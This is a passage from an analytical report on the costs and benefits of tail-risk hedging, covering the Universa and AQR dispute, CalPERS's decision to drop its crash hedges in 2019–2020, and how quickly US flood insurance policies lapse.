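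Suppose an investor with $1 million puts $50,000, or 5%, into Cambria's fund. At a loss of 6.84% a year, the investor loses $3,420 in the first year, or 0.34% of their wealth. The table assumes the same 5% allocation for every fund.

| Protection | Period | Yearly loss as a share of the hedge | Yearly loss as a share of the wealth protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly 5% puts (PPUT) | June 1986 to January 2026 | about half of the premiums | 3.2% |
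| Eurekahedge tail-risk index | End of 2007 to August 2020 | 2.65% | 0.13% |
| Eurekahedge tail-risk index, from its peak | September 2011 to September 2017 | about 13% | about 0.6% |
| Cambria Tail Risk ETF | April 2017 to December 2025 | 6.84% | 0.34% |
| Man AHL Tail Protect | 2009 to September 2017 | about 7% | about 0.4% |
| Capula, worst year reported | 2012 | 14% | 0.7% |

(The first entry for PPUT is an estimate. It assumes that the puts cost 0.5% of the portfolio a month on average, or 6% a year.)

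A reader who confuses the columns could take Cambria's 6.84% as the cost of protecting a whole portfolio, which overstates that cost twentyfold. The reader could also compare the Eurekahedge funds' 2.65% with PPUT's 3.2% and conclude that they cost about the same, when the puts cost 24 times as much as a share of the investor's wealth.

The puts also protect far more, which may be why they cost more. In the first quarter of 2020 they saved the investor 19.6% of the portfolio. A 5% holding in the Eurekahedge funds, which gained 44%, would have added only 2.2%.

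The last column still understates what the funds cost, because their money could have been in shares. The S&P 500 returned about 14% a year from 2018 to 2025, so the $50,000 in Cambria's fund would have earned about $7,000 there in a typical year. Adding the $3,420 the fund lost brings the total cost to about 1% of the investor's wealth. PPUT hardly has this problem, since it keeps almost all its money in shares.

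Public spending on protection can also look expensive or cheap, depending on what the loss is compared with. In a quiet year, the region in the earlier example loses its whole $150 million premium, a 100% loss on the hedge. If its economy produces $100 billion a year, the same premium is 0.15% of its income.

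## Does crash protection pay for itself once the whole portfolio is counted?

Crash protection can pay for itself, but only if it is cheap enough. People who sell tail hedges argue that a hedge should be judged by its effect on the whole portfolio, because nobody holds one on its own. A hedge that loses money in every quiet year can still leave its owner richer if it prevents one very large loss. The arithmetic is sound, and the best-known fund's record seems to confirm it. But most tests of ordinary puts find that investors would have done better to hold fewer shares than to buy the puts.

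### How a losing hedge can raise growth

Investment returns compound, so a portfolio that falls 50% has to gain 100% to recover. If a portfolio doubles one year and halves the next, its average return is 25% a year, but its owner has made nothing. Spitznagel, founder of the tail-hedging firm Universa, calls the cost of such swings the "volatility tax" in *Not All Risk Mitigation Is Created Equal* (2017).

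Suppose shares gain 12% in nine years out of ten and lose 40% in the tenth. An investor who holds only shares turns $100 into $166 over the decade, or 5.2% a year. Another puts 97% in shares each year and spends the other 3% on a hedge that pays eight times its cost in the crash year and nothing in the other nine. On its own, the hedge returns an average of only 80 cents for each dollar spent, yet this investor ends up with $173, or 5.7% a year.

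The hedge makes the portfolio 3% smaller in each quiet year, or 24% smaller after nine. In the crash year, the hedged portfolio loses 18% instead of 40%, so it keeps 37% more of its value than it would have unhedged. This just outweighs the earlier reduction, but small changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

| Assumptions | Shares alone, growth a year | 97% shares and 3% hedge, growth a year |
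|---|---|---|
| 40% fall once in 10 years, hedge pays 8 times its cost | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| 40% fall once in 10 years, hedge pays 5 times its cost | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 20% fall once in 10 years, hedge pays 8 times its cost | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| 40% fall once in 20 years, hedge pays 8 times its cost | 8.6% | 7.1% |

With a 40% fall once a decade, the hedge has to pay back at least 69 cents of each dollar spent to be worth buying for the whole portfolio. The monthly 5% puts in Cboe's index have paid back only about half of what they cost.

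Spitznagel ran a similar calculation on the S&P 500's actual returns over 20 years. His hypothetical hedge gained 900% in any year when the index fell more than 15%, which happened twice, and lost everything in the other years. Putting 3% of the portfolio into it raised growth by 0.67 percentage points a year. He chose the payoff so that the hedge broke even on its own, which is generous because even a fairly priced put should lose money on average. In his sequel, *Those Wonderful Tenbaggers* (2017), he tried smaller payoffs. The hedge had to gain about 800% in a crash year to beat the index in all three periods he tested, the longest of which was 100 years. He warns that an inexperienced imitator would probably gain less than that, and that too large a hedge slows the portfolio's growth.

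A hedge that removed every swing in the S&P 500 and cost nothing would add only about 1.1 points a year to long-run growth. This estimate assumes volatility of about 15% and follows a rule of thumb, which Dubach uses, that long-run growth is the average return minus half the variance. Any gain much above 1.1 points has to come from a hedge that made more money than shares did.

### When the loss is large compared with the buyer's wealth

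*Insurance makes wealth grow faster* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) applies the same reasoning to ordinary insurance, using a shipping example like Daniel Bernoulli's from 1738. A merchant with $100,000 sends out a ship. If it arrives, the merchant earns $4,000, but there is a 5% chance of losing the ship, which would cost $30,000 to replace. An insurer offers to cover the ship and the lost profit for $1,800. The expected payout is $1,700, so buying the insurance loses the merchant $100 on average. Yet if the merchant makes such a voyage every month, with the amounts always in proportion to their wealth, that wealth grows about 2.2% a month with insurance and 1.9% without.

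A merchant with $1 million and the same ship would do slightly better without the policy, because losing the ship would hardly hurt.

The same logic gives an upper limit on a premium. If a disaster would destroy a share *L* of the buyer's wealth and the annual hazard is *h*, full cover raises long-run growth only if it costs less than 1 − (1 − *L*)ʰ of that wealth each year. At a hazard of 1%, a buyer should pay at most 1.05 times the expected loss if the disaster would destroy 10% of their wealth, 1.38 times if it would destroy half, and 2.5 times if it would destroy 90%.

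By this test, which counts only money and not lives, the region in the earlier example is overpaying. Its $10 billion disaster equals a tenth of one year's output, and its premium is 50% above the expected loss. The case for paying more than the expected loss is much stronger for the worst AI disasters, which could destroy most of what a society has. For those disasters, though, it supports prevention and preparedness more than cash payouts.

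### Universa's record

Universa asks clients to judge it by a hypothetical portfolio with 3.33% in its fund and 96.67% in the S&P 500. That portfolio returned 11.5% a year after costs from March 2008 to March 2020, according to a client letter described in Institutional Investor's *If You Used This Hedging Strategy You'd Be Sleeping at Night*. *Nassim Taleb — and Universa — Versus the World* (Segal, 2020) reports that the index alone returned 7.9% a year. At those rates, $100 would have grown to about $369 in the portfolio and $249 in the index.

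In March 2020 the portfolio gained 0.4% while the index lost 12.4%. In the same letter's comparison, a portfolio that held the Eurekahedge index of tail-hedging funds instead of Universa's fund lost 11.4%, so the average tail-hedging fund barely helped at this allocation.

A gain of 3.6 percentage points a year is more than three times what compounding alone could plausibly add. If the figures are right, Universa's options must have paid out much more than they cost over those 12 years. The reason could be skill in choosing the options or luck in the dates, since the record starts six months before Lehman Brothers failed and ends in the month of the Covid crash.

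Outsiders can't tell which, because Universa doesn't publish its fund's yearly losses, its trades or its fees. It normally writes to clients once a decade, and Spitznagel told Segal that compliance rules stopped him from discussing performance. Segal obtained one audited figure from a source close to the firm, an average return on invested capital of 105.2% a year from 2008 to 2019. But a fund that lost everything in 11 of those years and gained about 2,360% in the other year would have the same average.

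The size of a reported return also depends on what counts as "capital." Universa reported a return of 4,144% for the first quarter of 2020. If a 3.33% holding had earned that, the whole portfolio would have more than doubled. The portfolio's 0.4% gain in March implies that the holding earned about 370% that month, assuming it was still 3.33% of the portfolio when the month began. The 4,144% figure must therefore use a smaller base. Advisor Perspectives repeats an analogy from the former risk manager Aaron Brown that someone who pays $100 a month to insure a $250,000 house earns 249,900% in the month it burns down.

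Little has been published since. Hedgeweek's *Black Swan hedge fund Universa up 100% amid April volatility, says allocator* reports a 100% gain on capital in April 2025, when US tariffs shook the markets, but that figure came from one investor through Reuters.

Advisor Perspectives tried to reproduce the record using old option prices. It simulated spending 3.33% of the portfolio each January on puts about 60% out of the money, with nearly two years until expiry.

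| Period | Deep puts and shares | 60% shares, 40% bonds | Shares alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 to March 2020, a year | 11.0% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| January 2006 to May 2020, a year | 9.4% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| January 2006 to December 2019, a year | 8.9% | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| November 2007 to January 2020, a year | 8.5% | 7.2% | 8.5% |
| November 2007 to February 2009, total | −31.8% | −33.3% | −52.2% |
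| February to March 2020, total | +13.5% | −12.3% | −20.9% |

The test makes Universa's claim believable, but the result depends heavily on the end date. Five extra months turned a portfolio slightly behind shares into one 1.2 points a year ahead. The most favourable evidence for the hedge is the comparison with the mix of shares and bonds. The hedged portfolio lost about as much as the mix in the 2008 crash, but grew 1.3 points a year faster from November 2007 to January 2020. However, Advisor Perspectives picked these puts partly because they would have matched Universa's reported gains in 2020, and it cautions that they trade thinly, so many buyers at once would push up the price.

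### Fewer shares and more cash

Investors can lose less in a crash by owning fewer shares. Roni Israelov's *Pathetic Protection*, the AQR study, found that this usually works better than buying puts. He compared the worst losses of portfolios with the same expected return. Wiggins reports that, by this measure, puts could even increase the losses they were meant to limit.

A rough calculation from the record since 1986 also suggests that holding fewer shares would have worked at least as well as buying crash protection. The put-protected index returned 7.9% a year and lost 38.9% at worst. If cash earned about 3% a year, a portfolio with 60% in shares and the rest in cash would have returned about the same and lost about a third at worst.

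Elm Wealth (2022) identifies a drawback of puts that is separate from their price. A put makes the investor's exposure to shares vary, because the protected portfolio moves almost fully with the market when shares are well above the strike and hardly at all when they are below it. A portfolio that is 30% exposed to shares half the time and 100% exposed the other half has 14% more volatility than one that stays at 65%. The average exposure is the same, so the investor takes more risk without a higher expected return.

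AQR has since run the comparison on real funds. In *Rebuffed*, Villalon looked at 99 funds that use options to soften losses, from January 2020 to January 2025. All of them returned less than the S&P 500, but 86% had a smaller worst loss. He then compared each fund with a mix of shares and Treasury bills that had the same average exposure to the market. Compared with their mixes, 81% of the funds had a larger worst loss, and only 14% had a higher return. AQR's *There Ain't No Such Thing as a Free Lunch* summarises a later journal article with similar results for "buffer" funds, which give up some gains for some protection against losses.

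These two studies count real fees, and the first covers both a sudden crash and a slow decline. But most of the funds in them also sell options to pay for the ones they buy, unlike a fund that holds only deep out-of-the-money puts, so the studies are weak evidence against Universa.

### Trend-following

In *Tail Risk Hedging*, AQR prefers trend-following, which earned money over the long run, although puts protect more directly in a crash. Campbell Harvey, Sandy Rattray and Otto Van Hemert reached a similar view in a 2021 book that the investment firm Alpha Architect summarises. Rolled puts did well in each of the eight worst falls in US shares between 1985 and 2018, but returned 7.4% a year less than cash over the whole period. Trend-following was far cheaper but less reliable.

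It is less reliable because it reacts only after prices have moved. Noguer i Alonso and Al-Fallouji (2026), in *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following*, model the trading signal as a running sum of past returns in which older returns fade away. If the signal stands at *M*, old returns fade at a rate γ and shares begin to fall at a steady rate *c*, the signal turns negative after

(1/γ) × ln(1 + γ*M*/*c*) years.

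Suppose shares have been rising 10% a year and a trend-follower adds up past returns, halving the weight of each one every 12 months. Its signal is then about 14%. If shares start falling by about 3.3% a month, the trend-follower begins betting against them after roughly four months, when they have already lost about 12%. If shares drop 20% in a day, a put gains value immediately, but the trend-follower takes the whole loss before turning defensive.

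AQR compared the strategies over bad periods lasting from a week to ten years, according to AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612% return*. Puts did much better in the short periods but fell behind in those longer than about three years, because the premiums kept adding up. The long decline of 2022 fitted this pattern. AQR found that trend-following made very strong gains that year, while the gains on many option hedges were disappointing.

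A mix of puts and trend-following may work better than either alone. Noguer i Alonso and Al-Fallouji simulated 2,000 one-year paths for the market and measured the average loss in the worst 5% of them. It was roughly 51% for shares, 47% with monthly puts 10% out of the money, 38% for trend-following and 24% for a half-and-half mix. The simulated market is harsh, with about three sudden jumps a year, mostly downwards, and shares that lose money on average. The simulation also prices the puts from recent volatility instead of market prices. They present the simulation as a check on the mechanism, so the ranking deserves more weight than the numbers.

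### The quarrel between AQR and Universa

In spring 2020, Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan* and was an adviser to Universa, accused AQR on Twitter of publishing flawed reports. AQR's co-founder, Cliff Asness, responded with insults, according to Financial Advisor's *Black Swan Author Spars With Quant Legend Over Tail Risk Hedges*.

After the Covid crash, newspapers widely reported option buyers' gains for March. AQR pointed out that such stories usually leave out the cost of the years before. It also argued that investors should worry more about losses that drag on for years, since those do more harm to long-term wealth. Spitznagel agrees with AQR about the news stories, and Dubach quotes him as saying that "any punter can devise a trade that does well in a crash."

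Universa objected that AQR had tested a different strategy. Spitznagel told Institutional Investor that "back tests from naive researchers are an unfortunate distraction" from 12 years of results. The objection is fair when it comes to strike prices. Advisor Perspectives notes that AQR's main test used monthly puts 5% out of the money and its other checks went no further than 20%, while Universa's 2020 gains look like those of puts much further out of the money. It adds that AQR's earlier paper doesn't specify its options well enough to repeat the test.

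But if only its own trades count, as Universa replied, and it doesn't publish them, nobody outside the firm can tell whether the strategy worked because of its design or because of two well-timed crashes.

Universa also chose a weak benchmark. Its research director compared its portfolio with a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds, which grew 1 percentage point a year more slowly than the S&P 500 over the 12 years. He was responding to CalPERS, the Californian pension fund that had dropped Universa shortly before the Covid crash. He left out trend-following, AQR's main alternative.

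### One River's test

Put buyers lose money partly because every put is also a bet against shares. By the Black–Scholes formula, holding a one-month put struck 5% below the market at 19% volatility is like shorting shares worth about 17% of the portfolio on an ordinary day. A put buyer can cancel this bet by using borrowed money or futures to own about 17% more shares.

Patrick Kazley of One River Asset Management made this adjustment in an October 2025 paper, *Heretical Thinking*, which Alpha Architect's *The Long Volatility Premium* explains. He used about 40 years of Cboe's monthly 5% puts and added enough shares to offset the puts' everyday bet on falling prices. According to Dubach, the combined portfolio beat shares alone, with lower volatility and a smaller worst loss.

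This is a fairer comparison than shares with puts against shares alone, but the answer depends heavily on how large the everyday bet was, which is a matter of judgement. Kazley capped the most extreme market moves before estimating it, because puts gain so much in a crash that those months would make the bet look bigger than it normally is. Bondarenko's loss of about 2 points a year, for the same Cboe index, also leaves out the exposure to shares, so the two results probably differ because Kazley and Bondarenko measured that exposure differently. Kazley's returns also leave out trading costs and management fees, and borrowing to buy extra shares costs money too. One River sells this kind of protection, and Kazley describes its approach to institutions in RCM Alternatives' *SuperCars, Salad, and Sumo Wrestlers* (2026).

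Goldman Sachs Asset Management, which also sells tail hedges, found almost no gain from compounding. In the firm's paper *From Defense to Offense*, Petrosyan and Weltmer (2026) simulated a nearly perfect hedge that gained in large market moves, had no overall exposure to shares and broke even on average. Adding it to a share portfolio raised the return by 0.008 percentage points a year, or $80 on $1 million. They note that the gain would probably be larger for investments with more extreme losses than shares.

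The hedge became useful only when the investor took more risk elsewhere. With a less reliable hedge and about 1.5% more in shares, the gain rose to 0.07 points, and to 0.3 points if the hedge also earned a small profit. Weltmer (2026) makes the same case to company pension plans in *Modernizing 60/40 with Tail-Risk Hedging Strategies*.

On this view, most of the benefit of a hedge is that it lets its holder take more risk elsewhere. This complicates the case for public preparedness. A country that keeps engineers who can run the power grid by hand might feel free to hand more of the grid to AI systems. It would gain from the AI but lose some of the safety it had paid for.

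### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares portfolios that carry the same risk, because a portfolio with puts is safer than shares alone and should earn less in good times. It counts all costs, including trading and fees, as well as the results of funds that closed. It also covers several crashes, some sudden and some slow, and doesn't start or end near a crash that would skew the result.

| Evidence | Equal risk? | Full costs? | Market falls covered | What its publisher sells |
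|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universa's portfolio, 2008–2020 | No, compared with riskier shares | After costs, but no details published | Two large crashes, both near the ends | Tail hedges |
| Israelov's study | Yes | No | Several since 1986, plus simulations | Trend-following and other alternatives to puts |
| Villalon's 99 funds, 2020–2025 | Yes | After fees | One sudden, one slow | The same |
| Kazley's test, about 40 years | Yes, by his own measure | No | Several | Tail hedges |
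| Petrosyan and Weltmer | Yes | Not applicable | Simulated | Tail hedges |

Universa's comparison with riskier shares makes its result more impressive, so the missing information about costs and yearly losses matters more. Nobody has published a test of deep puts that meets all the conditions, and it may not be possible for a long time, because four major falls in 36 years are too few to tell a good strategy from a lucky one.

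The price of options may matter more than these old results. Capstone's *Monitoring the Value of Hedging* found in 2025 that some hedges had recently been at their cheapest in nearly ten years. Capstone runs volatility funds, but the academics Dew-Becker and Giglio also found that the overcharge on index puts had disappeared. At a fair price, a small hedge costs a long-term investor much less than the record since 1986 suggests. It still loses money in most years, and someone has to keep approving the payment.

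## Why do buyers give up their protection before the disaster?

Buyers usually drop their protection because their accounts show the payments every year but not the benefit. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, dropped a hedge against a market crash shortly before the crash of March 2020 and missed a payout of more than $1 billion. Many other investors left tail-hedging funds in the 2010s, and half of new US flood insurance policies in the 2000s lapsed within about two to four years. Dropping protection isn't always a mistake, and CalPERS had a reasonable case for doing so.

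### How CalPERS bought a hedge and dropped it

CalPERS manages about $350 billion, more than any other US public pension fund, and keeps about half of it in shares. It lost 23% in a year during the 2008 crisis and, as Segal reports, had to sell shares at the bottom. In 2016 its chief investment officer, Ted Eliopoulos, asked his staff how to protect the fund from another crash. He got the idea from Nassim Taleb, according to Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge*.

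In August 2017 CalPERS hired two tail-hedging firms, Universa and LongTail Alpha, and started a smaller hedge of its own. It planned to review the hedges every three to six months, Institutional Investor reports. The hedges did well when shares fell in February 2018, and CalPERS quadrupled them over two years. At its peak, Universa's hedge protected about $5 billion of the fund's $200 billion in shares. Ted Eliopoulos, the chief investment officer, planned to protect about a tenth of the shares, but he left in late 2018.

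Ben Meng took over in January 2019. He doubted that this kind of hedging was worth its price and ordered a review of it, as part of a wider effort to use fewer outside managers.

That August, Andrew Junkin of the consultancy Wilshire Associates showed the board that the hedges had lost 82%. CalPERS had $200 million in them. He explained that they were meant to lose money in normal markets and might one day be up 1,000%. He said he was raising the subject early because on that day somebody would ask, "why didn't we do more of this?" (CalPERS 2019, transcript).

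Several of Meng's staff argued for keeping the hedges, but in October 2019 CalPERS decided to end them and gave the managers 90 days to sell. Universa's positions were gone by January. LongTail Alpha persuaded Meng to wait, so its hedge ran until 31 March.

The S&P 500 began its 34% fall on 19 February. Universa told clients that its fund gained 3,612% in March, and LongTail Alpha reported a gain of 929%. On 9 April Bloomberg reported that CalPERS had missed a payout of more than $1 billion. Meng denied that it was that large but gave no figure of his own, according to Institutional Investor's *CalPERS CIO*.

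The board had not heard that the Universa hedge was over. On 18 March a board member, Margaret Brown, asked Meng how the fund's "left-tail investments", its protection against the worst losses, were doing. He replied that such hedges should do well in a falling market and that most were performing as expected, according to CalPERS's *March 18 2020 Board of Administration Open* (2020). Brown complained on Facebook that he had not mentioned the abandoned hedge, Institutional Investor reports. Meng later said he had thought she was asking about the fund's whole plan for a crash. He said he had kept quiet about the sale until it was finished because the options were hard to sell and publicity could have lowered the price.

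### What the hedges cost and what they would have paid

Reported costs are hard to compare because they are percentages of different amounts. Institutional Investor wrote that CalPERS paid about 5 basis points (0.05%) for a programme that protected about $5 billion. That must be 0.05% of the whole fund, or about $175 million a year. If it were 0.05% of the $5 billion, the cost would be only $2.5 million a year, but Bloomberg found that CalPERS paid its two managers $25.7 million in fees alone in the year to June 2019.

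Bloomberg's figure for the cost that year, which came from CalPERS, is 4 basis points of the whole fund. Meng told the board that the hedges had cost 7, perhaps because he included the ones CalPERS ran itself. In CalPERS's published transcript, he also says "not even four basis points", but that refers to the roughly $150 million invested in the hedge, not its yearly cost.

The two sides also disagreed about the cost as a share of the assets protected. Meng put it at 3% to 5% a year. Universa put the cost of its own hedge at 1% to 1.5% over the whole time CalPERS was a client, according to Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb’s*.

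| Who gave the figure | Yearly cost | Share of what | In dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of Institutional Investor | 0.05% | Whole fund | $175 million |
| CalPERS, quoted by Bloomberg | 0.04% | Whole fund | $140 million |
| Meng | 0.07% | Whole fund | $245 million |
| Meng | 3% to 5% | Shares protected | $150 million to $250 million |
| Universa | 1% to 1.5% | Shares protected | $50 million to $75 million |

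(The first three rows assume a fund of $350 billion, and the last two assume that the hedges protected $5 billion.)

Meng's two figures agree if the hedges protected $5 billion in total. But Universa's hedge alone protected that much, and nobody has published how much LongTail Alpha protected. If LongTail Alpha protected a lot, the true rate was lower than Meng said.

Reports also differ on how much LongTail Alpha's hedge paid. Institutional Investor puts the final payment at $150 million to $175 million, while one of Bloomberg's sources said several hundred million. LongTail Alpha declined to comment. If the hedge gained 929% in March, as the firm's fund did, the holding must have been worth $15 million to $17 million at the start of the month to pay $150 million to $175 million, and about $29 million to pay $300 million. Either holding is possible for a fund that had $200 million in tail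 hedges the summer before.

Together, the two hedges would have paid at least $1.15 billion. At $140 million to $245 million a year, that is roughly five to eight years of premiums, or up to about nine if LongTail Alpha paid $300 million. So the hedges would have broken even if a crash like that of March 2020 came once every five to nine years. There were four major falls in 36 years, or one every nine. This estimate is rough, because the hedges grew over time and would also have paid something in smaller falls. It suggests that they were about fairly priced at best, and that they might have lost money over several decades even if CalPERS had kept them through March 2020.

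### Was dropping the hedge a mistake?

Meng defended the decision before the board on 20 April 2020, starting with cost. CalPERS expected its shares to earn 6% to 7% a year, so a hedge costing 3% to 5% would use up half of that return or more. He cited papers by Robert Litterman and Antti Ilmanen, which he read as showing that large, patient investors with little debt shouldn't buy this protection for the long term. His argument is strong if his cost figure is right, but much weaker at Universa's figure of 1% to 1.5%.

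His second objection was scale. He doubted that the options market could protect more than about $10 billion. At one point the fund was down $67 billion, so a $1 billion payout would have covered 1.5% of the loss. Eliopoulos's plan to expand the hedge to a tenth of the shares might have raised that to about 6%. Junkin had similarly told the board in August 2019 that $180 billion of shares was too much to hedge in some of the ways that work for smaller investors. But the hedge cost very little compared with the fund, and a billion dollars in cash would have bought a lot of cheap shares in March.

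Meng also argued that CalPERS had better protection. From mid-2018 it had put 15% of the fund into "factor-weighted" shares, chosen partly for their smaller price swings, and 10% into long-term US government bonds. He said these holdings offset more than $11 billion of losses between 21 February and 23 March 2020. Taleb replied, using what he called a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the same holdings would have cost about $30 billion in lost gains the year before. CalPERS's results for the year to June 2019 don't fit his estimate well. The magazine Chief Investment Officer reports that the factor-weighted shares returned 13.4%, more than 8 percentage points above the fund's ordinary index shares. Meng conceded that the bonds had protected the fund less well than he expected.

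CalPERS would have had the $11 billion even if it had kept its hedges. The fund held the factor-weighted shares and the bonds alongside the hedges for more than a year, and the hedges tied up only about 0.04% of its money. Meng replied that CalPERS no longer needed cash from the hedges because it had improved its ability to raise money in a crisis and, unlike with insurance, paid for that ability only when it used it.

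Meng said that even if he had known the pandemic was coming, he would have dropped the hedges and bet directly against shares, which would have been cheaper. That is true, but people buy insurance because they don't know when the disaster will come.

He had a stronger argument when he warned against "resulting bias", or judging a decision by how it turned out. His statement appears in Institutional Investor's *Nation's Largest Pension Fund Stopped Paying for Crash Insurance — in January*. Whether CalPERS was right to give up the hedges depends on their price and the chance of a crash, judged as of October 2019. Another board member, Jason Perez, asked the fund's consultants to ignore what had happened since, and they called the exit prudent, according to CalPERS's *April 20 2020 Investment Committee Open Session* (2020). The same rule applies to losses in quiet years, so the 82% loss that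 Junkin showed the board was no better evidence against the hedges than the missed billion-dollar payout was for them.

### The hedge as a line in the accounts

People who worked on the programme say that CalPERS measured the hedges in a way that guaranteed they would look bad. An investment fund usually compares its results with a benchmark, a mix of market indexes that it hopes to match or beat. According to Institutional Investor's sources, CalPERS had no separate benchmark for the hedges and judged them against the whole fund's benchmark. That benchmark rises when shares rise, which is when a hedge loses money. If the benchmark gains 7% and the hedge loses 80%, the hedge is 87 percentage points behind, even if it is losing what its buyer expected. It would have been fairer to compare the hedges' losses with the premium that CalPERS had planned to pay.

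The fund also reviewed the hedges alongside its ordinary outside managers, whose job was to beat the market. One source thought the hedges were dropped as part of a wider removal of managers who were failing to do so. Most of these sources are anonymous, and some lost the argument over the hedges. Ron Lagnado, who set up the hedge at CalPERS and has publicly criticised the decision, now works for Universa.

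Meng denied that he had judged the hedge on its own, telling the board that "one should not take an individual strategy out of the portfolio context". But Universa uses the same principle to argue for keeping a hedge, so the principle alone didn't settle whether to keep this one. Meng's main comparison also covered only the year to June 2019. He said that the factor-weighted shares and bonds earned about 0.6% of the fund more than ordinary holdings that year, while the hedges cost 0.07%. He acknowledged that the year was fairly calm and gave the hedges little chance to pay out.

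Other kinds of protection aren't treated this way because their cost doesn't appear in the accounts. CalPERS sold about $15 billion of shares before the US election in November 2016 to reduce its risk. Spitznagel points out that the fund then missed four years of gains on those shares, but nobody recorded the amount. An insurance premium does have its own line in the accounts, and Karyn Williams, a former investment chief at Farmers Insurance, told Segal that it looks like a drag on performance for most of its life. She added that some managers have changed their hedges to make that line look better.

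The people who decide may also have little to gain from waiting. Brandon Yarckin, Universa's chief operating officer, says that investment chiefs are rewarded for beating benchmarks, not for averting disasters, and that the money isn't theirs. He thinks this is why most of Universa's clients are rich individuals and families. Investment chiefs may also leave before a hedge pays off. Eliopoulos left about 16 months after he bought the hedges, and Meng stepped down in August 2020, after 19 months in the job. With a review every three to six months, a hedge that pays once in nine years would have to survive 18 to 36 reviews per payout, probably under several bosses.

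The hedge was easy to cancel because it was small. Meng's staff moved about $60 billion between strategies that year, and the hedge was a quarter of one percent of that amount, so Meng saw no need to tell the board. Marcie Frost, the chief executive, later told the board that "large monetary decisions versus large political decisions are two very different things".

### The wider retreat from tail-hedging funds

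Many investors bought tail hedges after the 2008 crisis and left when no new crisis came. By April 2013, Capula's tail-risk fund in London had lost almost half its assets, about $1.1 billion, in less than a year, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management. Capula had also cut its own flagship fund's holding in it. The tail fund run by Pine River, an American firm, lost 36% in 2012, and its assets shrank from $300 million to $200 million. Pine River had designed the fund to lose 2.5% a month, or about 26% a year, in flat markets.

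Investors had some reason to feel safer. In 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do whatever it took to save the euro, and by March 2013 the VIX had fallen to its lowest level since before the 2008 crisis. Many of these buyers had also bought out of fear after a crash, when protection costs most, and they sold when it was cheap.

Some funds closed, including those of AXA Investment Managers and Unigestion. Unigestion closed its fund the year before returns on funds of this kind peaked, and in 2012 it considered but rejected a relaunch. Its head of hedge funds, Nicolas Rousselet, said that for a long-term investor "it just never makes you money".

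By September 2017, Fox Business reports, many of the remaining funds had given up on extreme crashes and instead offered cheaper insurance against smaller, more common falls. Unigestion had begun to protect clients against bumpy markets by buying Japanese yen and selling South Korean won, since the yen tends to rise and the won to fall when investors are afraid. The firm said this protected less and cost less. Cheaper insurance makes quiet years easier to bear, but it leaves clients exposed to the disaster they originally wanted protection from. Spitznagel complained that most funds weren't bold enough to lose a lot of money in calm markets, which is the price of a huge gain in a crash.

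Some investors kept paying, or started to pay, through the same quiet years that led others to quit. PIMCO, a large investment manager, had $50 billion in tail-risk products in 2013, up from about $10 billion in 2009. Capula's fund recovered to $3.7 billion by 2017. It had lost money in most of those years, so the growth must have come from clients putting money in.

### Do households quit too?

A household that insures its own home doesn't answer to a board, and nobody measures it against a benchmark. If buyers quit only because of how institutions judge their managers, households should keep their insurance longer. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the National Flood Insurance Program, which the US government has run since 1968. Its policies last one year, so owners have to renew annually.

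Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, followed every new policy from 2001 to 2009 until it lapsed. The median policy lasted two to four years, depending on the year of purchase. CalPERS decided to drop its hedges after 26 months.

Of the 841,000 policies that began in 2001, 73% were still in force a year later and about a third after four years. Some ended because their owners moved, since a policy ends when its owner sells the house. In yearly surveys, 15.6% of Americans said they had lived somewhere else a year earlier. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how many policies would have survived if owners had moved at that rate every year and dropped their policies only when they moved.

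| Years after purchase | Policies from 2001 still in force | Share left if only movers had dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 49% | 71% |
| 3 | 39% | 60% |
| 4 | 33% | 51% |
| 5 | 29% | 43% |
| 6 | 25% | 36% |
| 7 | 22% | 31% |
| 8 | 20% | 26% |

Moving could therefore explain at most a little over half of the first year's lapses. It probably explains less, because the median American stayed in the same home for five to six years, longer than this rate implies.

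From the fourth year on, between 11% and 15% of the remaining policies lapsed each year, which is no more than the share of people who moved. So most of the owners who dropped their insurance without moving did so in the first three years, and those who got past the early renewals mostly seem to have kept it. In Carrier Management, Howard Kunreuther describes owners who cancel after several years without a claim. The 2001 figures suggest that owners cancel sooner, since more than a quarter of the policies lapsed before the second year.

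Many people who bought insurance out of fear soon dropped it. After Hurricane Katrina and the other storms of 2005, the number of policies rose 14.3% in a year, at least three times the usual growth. Of the 1.3 million new policies in 2006, 52% lapsed within three years, compared with 43% of those from 2003.

### Why flood policies lapse

Homeowners in high-risk areas, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year, are legally required to have flood insurance if their mortgage is federally backed. But banks often check only when they grant the loan, and they may then sell it to a lender in a part of the country where few people think about floods. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the large drop in policies after the first year. In their data, people in high-risk areas kept their policies no longer than people elsewhere, as you would expect if the rule wasn't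 working.

The magazine Resources looked at all the policies held in 2012 and found a different pattern. In the high-risk areas, 35% of policies inland and 41% on storm-prone coasts were more than six years old, compared with about 23% in the safest areas. Both findings can be true because Resources counted every policy held at one time, including many from before 2001, while Michel-Kerjan and colleagues followed only new buyers. A count at one time also misses most of the people who bought and quit between counts. In 2012, 38% of policies were no more than about two years old and almost 30% were older than six, so the programme had a group of long-term policyholders and a large group who stayed only briefly.

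Overcharging can't be the main reason people let their policies lapse. Before 2021 the government charged too little for flood insurance overall, and the programme ran up a debt of about $20 billion to the US Treasury. On average, people were dropping cover that cost less than its expected payout, unlike the buyers of stock index puts before 2012. A low premium can still be too much for a family living paycheck to paycheck, and Michel-Kerjan and colleagues accept that some families drop their cover for this reason.

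They also think many people ignore a risk once it seems small enough. In one laboratory experiment, many participants offered nothing for insurance against a rare loss. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 97% chance of three years without one, so most people who drop their insurance after three years have seen nothing to make them regret it.

Owners who made a small flood claim in their first year kept their policies longer than those who made none, perhaps because they had seen the insurance work. Those who claimed more than 75% of their cover dropped their policies sooner. Some had probably lost the house or left the area, and others may have believed that another big flood wouldn't come so soon.

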